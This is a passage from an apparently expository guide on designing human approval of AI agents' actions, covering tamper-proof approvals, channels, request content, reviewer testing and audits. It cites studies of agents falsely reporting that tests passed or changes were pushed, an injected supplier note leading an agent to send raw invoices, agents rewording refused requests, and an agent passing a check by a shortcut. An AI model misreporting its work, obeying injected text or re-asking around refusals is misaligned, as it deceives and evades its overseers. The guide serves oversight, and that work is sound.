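The service sends the message to the reviewer on duty because in a channel with ten members, each might assume that another will answer. When someone presses Approve, the chat platform sends the service a notification that identifies the account. The service verifies that the notification came from the platform, then checks that the account's owner is authorized to approve deletions. It should ignore a typed "yes", which might answer a different question.

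The message has to show the exact command and the folder it affects, in a form the reviewer can judge. The approval must apply only to that action. One way to ensure this is to use a hash, a short code calculated from data, which changes if the data changes. The service stores a hash of the command, its target and the agent's identity when it sends the message. Just before running the command, the harness recalculates the hash and goes ahead only if the two match.

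The hash must cover everything that determines what the command does. If the agent asks to run `cleanup.sh`, it could change the script after the reviewer approves the request, and the command would look the same, so the hash should include the script's contents. If the command takes the name of the folder to delete from a variable, the harness needs to fill in the name before anyone sees the request. A hash of the command won't change when someone puts new files in the folder, so the harness also has to recheck the folder before deleting it.

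An approval should work only once and only for a limited time. After someone answers or the time runs out, the service replaces the buttons with the result, so that a person scrolling through old messages doesn't approve something by accident. The service must also reject late clicks, because another device may still show an old copy of the message with its buttons.

Finally, the service logs the decision somewhere the agent can't alter. The chat history isn't a reliable log, because people can edit and delete messages. The log should contain the command, the hash, the time, the reviewer and exactly what the message showed. If the wrong folder is deleted, the team can find out whether the reviewer approved a bad request or the software ran something else.

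Other channels need the same steps with some changes. Email security software often opens links to check them, so a link that approves an action as soon as it opens could approve it with no person involved. The link should lead to a page where the reviewer logs in and presses a button. A phone should require unlocking before it accepts an approval. Code review is the easiest place to tie an approval to an exact action, because version control already gives each version of the code its own hash. The team should still check that an approval lapses when the agent adds another change, because some code-hosting services do this only if the project's owners turn the setting on.

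### Crowded channels, small screens and impersonation

Alerts sent to a chat program can get lost among lunch plans, meeting reminders and reports from other software. Clinicians face a similar problem in their record systems, whose inboxes mix test results with patients' questions, requests for repeat prescriptions and administrative notices. They can miss an important item among routine ones even when it reaches the right inbox.

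A team can create a channel just for approvals. This keeps requests together, but if people mute the channel, they have to remember to check it, as they would a dashboard, and it is harder to search. A direct message to one named person is better for urgent requests.

Reviewers can approve a request quickly on a phone, but it is harder to inspect one there. A small screen may cut off a long command before an important part, such as the last folder in a path. The reviewer also can't easily compare that folder with other backups. The service can therefore allow different answers on different devices. Refusing is usually safe from any device, with exceptions such as a request to cancel a leaked password. For an approval, the service can require the whole request to fit on the screen or ask the reviewer to use a computer.

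When reviewers approve requests in chat, attackers may copy the familiar request message and add a link to a fake login page, or take over a reviewer's chat account and approve requests themselves. For severe and permanent actions, the service can ask the reviewer to log in again, so that access to the chat account alone isn't enough.

An agent that can write in chat might also post something that looks like an approval request or an answer to one. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, the manager of platform engineering configured auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails to other people. Vorwerck presents this as a preference about who speaks for whom, but it would also help stop an agent from sending fake requests. The approval service provides stronger protection if it accepts only answers to messages that it sent.

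### Login prompts and number matching

Many companies ask employees to confirm a login by pressing a button on their phone. An attacker who has stolen a password can keep trying to log in, which sends a new request each time, until the employee approves one by mistake or to make the requests stop. Security specialists call this MFA fatigue. MFA stands for multi-factor authentication, which requires more than one proof of identity. In September 2022, an attacker used this method against an Uber contractor, who did not approve the first requests but eventually accepted one.

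Repeated requests are dangerous even when each one is unlikely to succeed. Suppose a person wrongly accepts 2 per cent of them. If the chance is the same each time, the probability of at least one mistake in n requests is:

1 − 0.98ⁿ

After 50 requests, this is about 64 per cent. An agent that rewords a refused request and tries again gets extra chances in the same way, even without bad intent. The approval service should therefore count repeated requests for the same result and stop the agent after a few refusals.

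The usual remedy for careless approval of login prompts is number matching, which Microsoft made compulsory for push notifications in its Authenticator app in 2023. The login screen shows a number, and the person must type it into the phone. Someone who didn't start the login can't see the number, so they can't let an attacker in with an absent-minded tap. An attacker can still phone them, pretend to be from the IT department and read the number out.

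Number matching would help with agents in one situation, where a developer starts an agent on a computer and approves its actions on a phone. The developer would have to copy a number from the agent's session to approve an action, which would prevent them from approving a request from someone else's agent. It wouldn't show that they had read the command, because the number has nothing to do with what the command does.

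A better version for dangerous actions would ask the reviewer to type part of the action, such as the name of the folder to delete, so that they have to look at the name at least once. But reviewers could copy folder names as mechanically as Bainbridge's plant operators wrote down instrument readings. The team should use this step only for its few most serious requests, because people would probably start copying and pasting if it applied to all 109 requests a day.

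### When a dashboard works better

A dashboard is separate from people's usual tools only if they do their main work elsewhere. If the example team's two reviewers only reviewed requests, they would have the queue open all day, and chat messages would take them away from it. The neglect at Facebook and Google involved developers who had other work to do.

Facebook's security engineers use a dashboard to review alarms from Zoncolan, a tool that looks for ways untrusted data could reach sensitive parts of the company's code. They can filter the alarms by project, location and the path the data takes, which lets them find every instance of a newly discovered kind of fault. This would be very difficult with messages arriving one at a time.

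Zoncolan posts its most reliable alarms as comments in code review. Alarms that need an expert's opinion go to the security engineer on call, and the rest appear on the dashboard after the code has joined the main codebase. Over six months, Zoncolan stopped 211 severe issues in code review and found another 122 in the main codebase, so more than a third came from the part of the system that used a dashboard. These figures don't show which channel works better, because the team deliberately sent different kinds of alarm to each.

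Dashboards also suit decisions that depend on several requests at once. Three agents might each ask to delete a different copy of the same backup. Any one deletion would be harmless, but all three would leave no copies. Reviewers who see the requests as separate messages could easily approve them all, especially if the messages go to different people. On a dashboard, a reviewer could sort the requests by what they affect and notice that all three involve the same backup.

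Reviewers also need a dashboard for investigation. A reviewer who suspects that an agent has misunderstood its task will want to see its earlier actions, its previous requests and what happened after each approval, which is too much to fit in a chat message.

### A message for the decision and a dashboard for the record

Most teams will want both a dashboard and messages in the channels they already use. The approval service can keep one list of requests, send individual requests to reviewers as messages, and show all pending and decided requests on the dashboard. A decision in either place must immediately close the request in the other, or one reviewer could approve what another has just refused.

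For the example team under Screen A, about five urgent requests a day would go to a reviewer as direct messages with Approve and Refuse buttons. The rest would wait on the dashboard for the next batch. When it was ready, a single message would link reviewers to it so they wouldn't have to remember to check the dashboard.

The message for an urgent request should contain enough information for an ordinary decision, with a link only for reviewers who want to investigate. In the trial by Sacarny and colleagues, about 95 per cent of the emails about the legal requirement reached the clinicians. At least 62 per cent of the clinicians opened one, but only 35 per cent clicked on a link. The trial chose clinicians who had been neglecting the database, so reviewers with an agent waiting should do better, but each extra step still gives them another chance to put the task off.

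Each message can also include a button like Tricorder's "Not useful", which reviewers can use to tell a rule's owner that a request didn't need human review. Someone should check a sample of these requests before the team loosens the rule, because a reviewer could also press the button after approving a dangerous action without noticing the danger.

Someone also needs to be responsible for checking the record. Otherwise, a dashboard of past decisions will get as little use as Google's list of bugs did. The team could give the job to a different person each week and send them a few figures, such as how many requests expired unanswered and which rules produced the most approvals. That person would then open the dashboard with a specific question to answer.

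## Writing a request that a reviewer can judge

Even the right reviewer, reading carefully, can judge a request only if it contains the information they need. Many requests show little more than a command, and a reviewer can read the whole command without learning what it will do.

### What a bare command leaves out

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. ("YOLO mode" is a nickname for running an agent without permission checks.) User review played a part in 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request didn't show what the command would do to the user's files. A few involved both.

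These counts can't show how often a poor request leads to harm, because people report failures and leave out the many approvals that turned out fine. Also, only 158 of the 290 reports describe confirmed harm, and the rest describe possible attacks or weaknesses.

In one example, a user asks Codex to replace one word in a file, and Codex requests approval for a chain of shell commands that checks whether the file exists, makes the replacement and then searches the file. One of the user's options would also stop Codex from asking about later commands that begin with `sed -i`, which can edit other files. Short commands can be just as hard to judge. Approving `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, runs whatever the script contains.

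### One request, rewritten

Suppose the agent that is trying to free disk space asks to run `rm -rf "$OLD_BACKUPS"`. The command deletes a folder and everything in it, but the reviewer can't see which folder, because a variable holds the name. A better request would look like this:

| Part of the request | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Effect | Permanently deletes 212 backup files (340 GB) |
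| What it touches | The folder `/srv/backups/2025` on the customer database server |
| Can anyone undo it? | Only in part. The second backup server has copies of 180 files. Off-site archive: not checked. |
| Why it needs a person | A standing rule sends all deletions of backups for review |
| Assigned task | "Free some disk space before tonight's import" |
| Evidence | List of files from a trial run at 10:02; search for copies at 10:03 |
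| Agent's explanation (unverified) | These backups are old and no longer needed |
| Exact command | `rm -rf /srv/backups/2025` |

The reviewer can now see that 32 files may have no other copy and that the person who set the task never mentioned backups. The sensible response is to refuse the request or have someone check the archive first.

The effect and the target come first because people don't read everything. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 32 per cent of respondents said they check the file a request names, and 25 per cent said they focus on the command or title. The same researchers recommend the line about undoing the action, which matters because recovery is often impossible. Among the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether users got their files back, 40 per cent involved some permanent loss.

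The reason for the review helps the reviewer decide what to look for. A review triggered by a rule that covers every deletion is no sign that anything is wrong with this one, but an automated reviewer that flags it may have detected something specific. The request quotes the task in the user's own words because someone other than the reviewer may have set it, and an agent's paraphrase might make the deletion sound like part of the task.

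The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) suggests five questions to ask before approving a command: what it touches, whether it uses a broad wildcard, whether anyone can reverse it, whether its output could expose a secret such as a password, and whether the agent could get the same information by only reading. These are good questions, but under Screen A each of the example team's reviewers would have to ask them about 55 times a day. Software can answer most of them before the request goes out.

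### Testing what reviewers need to see

Sometimes a proposed action looks harmless even when the reviewer can see every detail of it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the reviewer can spot the problem only if they know where the file's contents came from.

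The researchers had 80 volunteers each decide on 12 requests, half of them harmful. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| What reviewers saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
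| The same facts, with the overall consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

People refused slightly more harmless requests as the displays improved, but this doesn't explain the whole gain. Their sensitivity (d′) rose from about 1.3 with the short description to 1.8 with the stated consequence, so they also became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The benefit of stating the consequence, instead of leaving people to work it out from the log, is less certain. The adjusted estimate was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from a reduction of about 20 points to an increase of about 4. Stating the consequence didn't seem to help when the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with either display.

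Harmful requests are much rarer in a real queue, so people would probably approve a larger share of them. But even with the slower displays, people took well under the two minutes that the example team allows for each request, so its reviewers have time to read better requests.

### Evidence from outside the agent

The rewritten request puts the agent's explanation on its own line and marks it as unverified, because agents' accounts of their work are incomplete and sometimes wrong. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with automatic logs of the agents' actions in 5,115 sessions. On average, a report mentioned 9.4 per cent of the actions.

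This figure mostly reflects how short the reports were. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. The researchers matched each claim to at most one action, so an accurate report of that length could cover no more than about 7 per cent of the actions. A summary that listed all 59 would be useless.

Claims that the log didn't support are more worrying. In one report, the agent said that all tests had passed, although it had only searched the test files and never run them. In another, the agent said that it had sent its changes to the shared server, but the log showed no such step. The study gives no reliable rate for these claims, because the language model that checked them often disagreed with a human coder. It did find that the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of what it had done. Such a report would especially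 reassure a reviewer who had approved the plan.

These were reports on finished work, but the same kind of model writes the explanation in an approval request. The approval service should therefore take its facts from the harness, the file system and the team's records. For example, the harness can do a trial run of the command on a copy of the files, with network access turned off, and record what changes.

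In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested trial runs with a language model as the reviewer. They wrote 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command secretly deleted or overwrote files. Each had a harmless twin that differed only in the code the command ran. When the model saw only the conversation and the command, harm occurred in 17.6 per cent of the dangerous tasks, and the model blocked commands in 61.8 per cent of the harmless ones. When it also saw the results of a trial run, these figures fell to 7.8 and 1.0 per cent.

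The researchers also had the model predict a command's effects from the files it used. Harm fell to 3.9 per cent, but the model still blocked 61.8 per cent of the harmless twins. Observing the effects therefore helped mainly by clearing commands that only looked suspicious. Some products offer a model's description of a command it hasn't run. That description may be useful, but it is a prediction, and the request should label it as one.

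A person might not benefit as much as the model did, but would at least have little to read. In a separate set of tasks, the researchers' software cut the typical record of everything a command did from 62.5 kilobytes to 0.9 kilobytes, or roughly 150 words.

A trial run can't show everything. A malicious script might detect the copy and do nothing harmful until it runs for real. Nobody can try out sending an email, but the request can show the full text, the recipients and the source of each attachment. The software that traces sources will also make mistakes. In a test with 120 violations, Hossain and colleagues' version detected 107, reported missing evidence for six and gave no warning about the other seven. Where the software has no evidence, the request should show that, as the line about the off-site archive does.

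### Why a clearer display can mislead

Another approach is to show reviewers everything the agent did. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested how well people could use such records in three studies of 12 people each. In the first, which included the aquarium passes, nine participants found the record too long or repetitive. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of them worked out the right answer.

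The second study compared three kinds of summary. People recognised 39 per cent of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 per cent with a short text linked to sources, and 65 per cent with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The ranking is tentative because the tasks differed between the kinds of summary. But participants often said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart drew the most attention to that process.

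The third study tested the display described earlier, which combined the list of requirements with the full record. People who correctly identified an error took 230 seconds, compared with 271 with the record alone, but overall accuracy rose only from 73 to 77 per cent. When people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, up from 3.6. The study had so few participants that even the time saving is uncertain.

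The false confidence may come partly from the source of the display's information. The researchers filled in the list by hand from the agent's own record, so if the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement, the display showed a green tick. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the facts came from independent records, and people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better when the display stated the consequence. But those statements were always correct, and Hossain's team wants to test next whether people notice wrong ones. Until someone tests this, an approval request should use ticks only for facts that the software has checked, and link each one to its evidence.

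### Making people stop and think

A clear request doesn't help if the reviewer approves it without reading it. Designers can interrupt that habit in several ways, all of which have drawbacks.

The mildest measure is to vary the request's layout with the kind of action, which should slow habituation. A request to delete files could prominently show how many, and a request to send an email could prominently show the recipient. The Approve and Refuse buttons should stay where they are, or someone will eventually press the wrong one. A new layout can't make up for missing information, though. In Hossain and colleagues' study, volunteers who saw only a short description approved more than half of the harmful requests, in sessions of just 12 decisions.

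A stronger method is cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept a computer's recommendation. For example, they might have to give their own answer before seeing the computer's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that such designs reduced overreliance on AI significantly more than simply showing explanations did. However, people tended to like and trust a system less when they performed better with it. The designs most helped people with a high "need for cognition", meaning those who enjoy mental effort.

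Before seeing the agent's explanation or an automated reviewer's verdict, the reviewer in a review queue could decide whether the task requires deleting backups. This kind of cognitive forcing would probably help least with reviewers who most want to click through. Users who dislike a check may also remove it, as many Claude Code users have done by switching off permission checks. A team should save cognitive forcing for the five or so most serious requests a day and make sure reviewers can't turn it off.

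Requiring a typed reason works similarly. To explain why a folder is safe to delete, a reviewer has to think about the folder, and the team gets a record of what the reviewer believed. But people can type "ok" as automatically as they press a button. If each reason took 20 seconds to write, requiring one for every request under Screen A would take 36 minutes a day and produce mostly stock phrases. The requirement should apply only to approvals, so that refusing never takes more effort than approving.

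### When a hard stop works too well

The strongest method is a hard stop, which prevents the person from going ahead. In 2010 Strom and colleagues published a trial of a "nearly hard stop" in two Philadelphia hospitals, meant to keep clinicians from prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with an antibiotic that can dangerously strengthen its effect. After 57.2 per cent of these alerts, clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, according to Penn Medicine. The figure was 13.5 per cent in the control group, which had the usual procedure.

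The university's review board stopped the trial after six months because four patients had waited too long for a drug they needed. None came to harm, but International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports that the delays lasted up to three days. The 194 nearly hard stops led to about 85 more changes of course than expected at the control group's rate, or one known delay for roughly every 21 extra changes.

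Delays like these aren't typical of alerts. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, found that almost all the studies it covered reported better prescribing. But it also describes a case where surgical infections rose after an alert was introduced to shorten antibiotic courses around heart surgery.

A hard stop blocks a normally dangerous action even when an exception makes it necessary, so it works best for actions the team would forbid outright. For anything else, the team needs a quick way past it, such as a second person on call who can approve the action. Someone also has to follow up on what the stop blocked. The researchers in the Philadelphia trial found the delays because they were monitoring patients. A team that counted only the dangerous actions it prevented would have missed the delays and considered the stop a success.

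### Answers beyond yes and no

Approve and Refuse don't cover everything a reviewer may want to do. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, four of the 12 participants wanted to suggest an alternative when the agent stopped for approval.

The simplest addition is a comment from the reviewer when they refuse a request. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* advises users to propose a safer alternative when they refuse, since this is often the fastest way forward. Wu and colleagues' automated reviewer also gave reasons for its refusals. In one task, it blocked a database update because the database shrank during the trial run, which suggested that the command was destroying data. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the part of the update that the user needed.

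A reviewer may also want to rule out a whole approach. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limits they had tried to set. The researchers recommend separate answers for refusing one action and refusing every way of achieving the same result. For the backups, these might be "Don't delete this folder" and "Free the space without deleting any backups".

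The second answer needs more than a message to the agent. Zhong and colleagues found 56 reports in which an agent failed to follow explicit instructions, sometimes because the software had dropped them while shortening a long session. When a reviewer rules out an approach, the harness should enforce that decision, in this case by removing the agent's permission to change backup folders until the task ends.

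Editing is useful when the request is nearly right. For example, a reviewer could limit the deletion to the 180 files that have copies elsewhere. The software must then repeat the trial run and show the new effect before deleting anything, because a reviewer's typing mistake can delete the wrong files as easily as an agent's error can.

Reviewers should also be able to ask for more information. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues let people answer that they had too little information to judge, and concluded that this was a valid answer for several tasks. In the backup example, the reviewer could press a button to search the off-site archive. The harness should run the search, because the agent would only give more of its own account. If reviewers keep asking for the same fact about one kind of action, the team should include that fact in requests for that action.

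Even a plain yes can be ambiguous, because it may cover one action or many. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They found no way within the app to withdraw folder access during a session in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, and an old session still had that access when reopened. The Claude chatbot sometimes created an email draft without asking, even though they had set that permission to "Needs approval".

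An Approve button should cover one action, once, and its label should make that clear. A reviewer who wants to allow a class of actions should write a standing rule on a separate page that lists what else the rule would permit.

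## Testing whether the review still catches errors

The example team now has a workable screen, a ranked queue and requests that state the facts, but it still doesn't know how many of each day's nine harmful requests its reviewers refuse. The queue's own figures, such as approval rate and decision time, are weak evidence of this. Careful and careless reviewers can have almost the same approval rate, and a fast decision may come from haste or from a clear request.

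Asking reviewers how confident they are doesn't help much either. In *Looks Fine to Me*, a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, 36 programmers wrote small Python functions with a coding agent. In two of each person's six tasks, the agent's code had a hidden defect but passed the automatic checks. The programmers found and fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 such tasks with usable results. In 34 of the other 43 (79 per cent), they rated their confidence in the defective code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one.

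In 65 of the 71 tasks, the programmers did more than the compulsory check, but often they ran a test that couldn't have exposed the fault. For example, one function had to total a member's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal the fault, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would give the wrong balance. In five tasks, programmers produced output that exposed the fault but didn't recognise it.

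Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. The longer figure includes the time they spent repairing the code, so the difference is weaker evidence than it seems for using time as a measure of care.

### Six measures in order of worth

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded tests refused | The share of known dangerous requests that reviewers catch | Tests may be easier than real cases |
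| Harm found later among approved requests | Real misses | Some harm takes months to appear, or never does |
| Agreement with a second reviewer who can't see the first decision | Misses that one of the two caught | Both may miss the same things |
| Time per request | Approvals too fast for anyone to have read the request | A slow reviewer may be thinking about something else |
| Runs of approvals | A reviewer who has stopped refusing | Long runs are normal when harm is rare |
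| Age of the oldest waiting request | Too few reviewers for the queue | The backlog also shrinks when people stop reading |

Seeded tests come first because the team knows which planted requests are dangerous and how many of them each reviewer saw. With real requests, the team learns this only if someone investigates.

### How airports test their screeners

Airports run seeded tests on a large scale through threat image projection. The X-ray machine adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the picture of a passenger's bag, and the screener has to report it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta et al., 2022) gives three reasons for doing this. It shows screeners threats more often, gives them feedback that real threats almost never provide, and measures their performance.

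*Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) reports that the machine notifies screeners when they have found a projected threat, missed one, or raised an alarm on a bag without one. After a correct report, the screener examines the bag again without the added image, because the real bag still needs to be checked.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.2 million threat image projection tests taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the scores with results from covert tests, in which people tried to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the projection tests had nearly 50 per cent higher odds of finding the prohibited item.

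Scores were higher on projected threats than in the covert tests, where screeners found 79 per cent of items. An airport therefore can't assume that a screener who finds 90 per cent of projected threats will find 90 per cent of real ones. In an approval queue, reviewers' scores on seeded errors are likewise better for spotting changes over time than for estimating how much harm gets through.

### What twenty tests can tell a team

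Suppose the example team adds one seeded test for every 50 requests. Under Screen A that is about 2.2 a day, or 20 in about nine working days, and the tests take less than five minutes a day to review. If the reviewers refuse 17 of the 20, their catch rate is 85 per cent. Wilson's method, a standard way of finding the uncertainty in a proportion, gives this range:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

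The reviewers caught 17 of the 20 tests (p = 0.85, n = 20), so the 95 per cent confidence interval (z = 1.96) for their catch rate runs from 64 to 95 per cent. If the tests are as hard as real requests, the reviewers could be missing between one harmful request every two days and three a day.

This is too imprecise to choose between screens. Screen B was worth using only if reviewers kept about 95 per cent of their catch rate. The team would need about 680 tests under each screen to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop in the catch rate from 90 to 85 per cent. Running that many under Screen A would take more than a year.

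Twenty tests are enough to detect a large drop in the refusal rate, though. Reviewers who refused only half of harmful requests would have about a 1 in 800 chance of refusing 17 or more of the 20. If they did as badly as the testers whose prompts Anthropic swapped, they would refuse about three.

The team should wait much longer before judging individual reviewers. Each reviewer would see about ten tests in those nine days, and a score of eight out of ten is compatible with a true rate from 49 to 94 per cent. Buser and colleagues found that a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners, required roughly 100 tests per person. They recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for someone, which took 214 tests on average. A reviewer in the example team would need most of a working year to see 214 tests.

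The team also needs to know how often reviewers refuse harmless requests, because a reviewer who refuses everything will pass every test. With this rate and the pass rate on the tests, the team can calculate the reviewers' sensitivity (d′).

### Whether testing improves detection

Tests might also improve reviewing by reducing the low-prevalence effect. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for rare letters among similar ones. In some blocks, the researchers mixed in extra trials that always contained a target and told the students afterwards where it was. In those blocks, students found more of the real targets without raising more false alarms. In one experiment, detection rose from 68.0 to 75.6 per cent.

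When students searched for two letters but the extra trials contained only one of them, the benefit didn't extend to the other. Eye tracking suggested this was because the extra trials led students to look first at shapes resembling the letter in those trials, rather than to inspect more of the display before giving up. A team that seeds only suspicious deletions may therefore get better at catching deletions but no better at noticing a leaked password.

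The rate of tests was also far higher than most teams would accept. The first experiment added one extra trial for every five real ones, ten times the rate in the example. At that rate, the team would spend about 44 minutes a day reviewing 22 tests. One test in 50 is enough for measurement, but there is little evidence that it would improve detection. The airport data can't show whether it would, because every screener received projected threats.

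Any boost to attention may be brief. Some tasks in *Looks Fine to Me* had defects that openly failed the automatic checks. Programmers fixed 12 of the 24 hidden defects that came right after such a failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, and some defects were much harder to find than others, so the researchers treat the result as suggestive. If it holds for review queues, a reviewer who catches a seeded test will be alert for the next request but perhaps not the one after. The team should time its tests at random, sometimes with two close together, so that reviewers can't relax after passing one.

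### Making a test that can do no harm

A seeded test must be safe if the reviewer approves it, because it exists to detect mistaken approvals. The approval service should create the request itself, with no agent waiting on it and no command the harness could run. Any folder or password in the request should also be a decoy, in case a fault causes something to run anyway.

The service must also keep tests from disrupting real work. If a test replaces a genuine request, the service must restore that request afterwards, as the airport machine does with the bag. It should show the reviewer the result immediately, because someone who thinks they have spotted an attack may wake a colleague or shut down a server. Tests of urgent requests should run in quiet periods, and the log should mark every test so that nobody later mistakes it for an incident.

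The team's own history of harmful or nearly harmful requests is a good source of tests, with the names changed. Each test should include the same evidence as a real request, including the results of a trial run, or reviewers will learn that a request without evidence is a test. The set should cover every serious kind of harm and range from obvious to subtle. At the airport, the average score rose above 90 per cent, and so many screeners scored close to the maximum that the tests no longer distinguished well between them. The number of tests needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 in the first half-year to 189 in the last.

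### What reviewers should know about the tests

Reviewers should know that the tests exist, what the team does with the results and who sees them, but not when a test will come. The airport's screeners knew about their tests. Secret testing would probably damage trust once somebody noticed, and reviewers who know about the tests have an extra reason to read what they are reviewing.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) propose planting known errors in agents' work, but warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance. A company could use the data to rank staff. They also mention Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less useful once people aim for it. A reviewer under pressure to score well might study the style of the tests instead of the risks in the requests.

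Reviewers may learn to recognise tests even without trying. Buser and colleagues cite Riz à Porta's finding that screeners at one airport thought that about a third of the projected test images looked unrealistic. Scores rose in Buser and colleagues' own data, but they couldn't tell whether this reflected greater skill or growing familiarity with the images. A review team can check whether its reviewers recognise tests by comparing catch rates on new and reused ones. If reviewers catch 95 per cent of the reused tests and 70 per cent of the new ones, the 70 per cent figure is the better guide to how well they catch real errors.

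Reviewers who know about the tests may also fail to report a dangerous request that they correctly refuse, because they think it is probably a test. If the request was real, the agent that made it is still running. The immediate result message helps because a reviewer who refuses a suspicious request and sees no such message knows to report it. Buser and colleagues describe the opposite danger at airports, where screeners may assume a bag is safe once the machine indicates that it contains no projected threat. Any message about a real request should therefore say only that it was not a test.

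The team can also copy the airports' covert tests. A colleague could run an agent in a sealed copy of the system, give it a task that leads it to propose something harmful, and let the request take the usual route. This tests the screen as well as the reviewer. An ordinary seeded test starts in the queue, so it can't reveal harmful actions that never reach the queue.

### Using the other measures

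Harm found later is the most direct evidence of real misses, but a team that waits for incidents will learn slowly. It can take a random sample of approved requests and investigate each one properly. If the reviewers catch 85 per cent of harmful requests, about 1.3 per cent of the requests they approve will be harmful, so a sample of 50 will often contain none. If they catch only 13.6 per cent, the sample should contain three or four. An audit of this size, like 20 seeded tests, will reveal a collapse in the catch rate but not a modest decline.

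Auditors should check how the agent got its result as well as the result. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes an agent in a biology laboratory that had to average the speeds of a group of flies. It used the speed of one fly instead, and by luck its answer was close enough to pass the automatic check. An auditor who finds a real miss should also ask whether the request contained enough information for a careful reviewer to refuse it. If it didn't, the team should fix the request.

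A second reviewer can provide evidence sooner, provided they decide without seeing the first decision. The raw rate of agreement is almost useless. Two people who each approve 95 per cent of requests at random will agree about 90 per cent of the time. The team should look at the harmful requests each person refused. Suppose the first reviewer caught 12, the second caught 10, and 8 of these were the same. If the two work independently, the estimated total is:

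12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15

Together they found 14 harmful requests, so they probably both missed about one. If they tend to overlook the same kinds of request, as people and Anthropic's automated reviewer seemed to, they both missed more than that. Under Screen A, a second look at one request in five would take 44 minutes a day and cover about 15 harmful requests in eight working days.

Time per request is useful mainly for finding approvals that came too fast for the reviewer to have read the request. The rewritten backup request has nearly 100 words, which take about 25 seconds to read, so a reviewer who approves it after two seconds has read very little of it. The clock should start when the request opens on the screen, and the team should compare reviewers with their own past times, since some people read faster. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while approval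 rates stay the same, or that fail to rise when requests get more complicated. They also propose tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes are higher. Clicks and keystrokes are a poor substitute, because the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* typed for a smaller share of their time on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect.

Whether a long run of approvals is a warning sign depends on how common harmful requests are. Under Screen A, 8.3 per cent of requests are harmful, so a perfect reviewer has only about a 1 per cent chance of approving 50 in a row, and a run that long is worth discussing with the reviewer. If only one request in 80 were harmful, the chance would be 53 per cent, and the same run would not be a warning sign.

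The age of the oldest request is worth tracking because reviewers have a reason to hurry when the backlog grows. It doesn't directly measure errors, but the team can use it to notice a growing backlog and respond before the catch rate falls.

### Repairing what the tests find

| What the team sees | Likely problem | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Audits find no harm in any request from one rule | The rule flags harmless work | Narrow or retire it |
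| Reviewers miss more tests late in a session | Fatigue | Breaks, rotation and shorter shifts |
| Reviewers miss more tests when the queue is long | Overload | Slow the agents or add a reviewer |
| Both reviewers miss the same kind of test | An unclear request or a gap in knowledge | Rewrite the request, train the reviewers, or send it to a specialist |
| One reviewer does worse over many tests | Competing work, lost skill or pressure to approve | Protect review time, provide practice and remove the pressure |
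| Reviewers pass tests, but audits find harm | The tests are too easy or too familiar | Replace them |

Some evidence from hospitals supports retiring alerts. Xie, Liu and He (2026), in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, describe a programme in which nursing informatics specialists systematically looked for alerts to remove or redesign, which reduced interruptions to nurses. They advise hospitals to track safety as well as the number of alerts after such changes.

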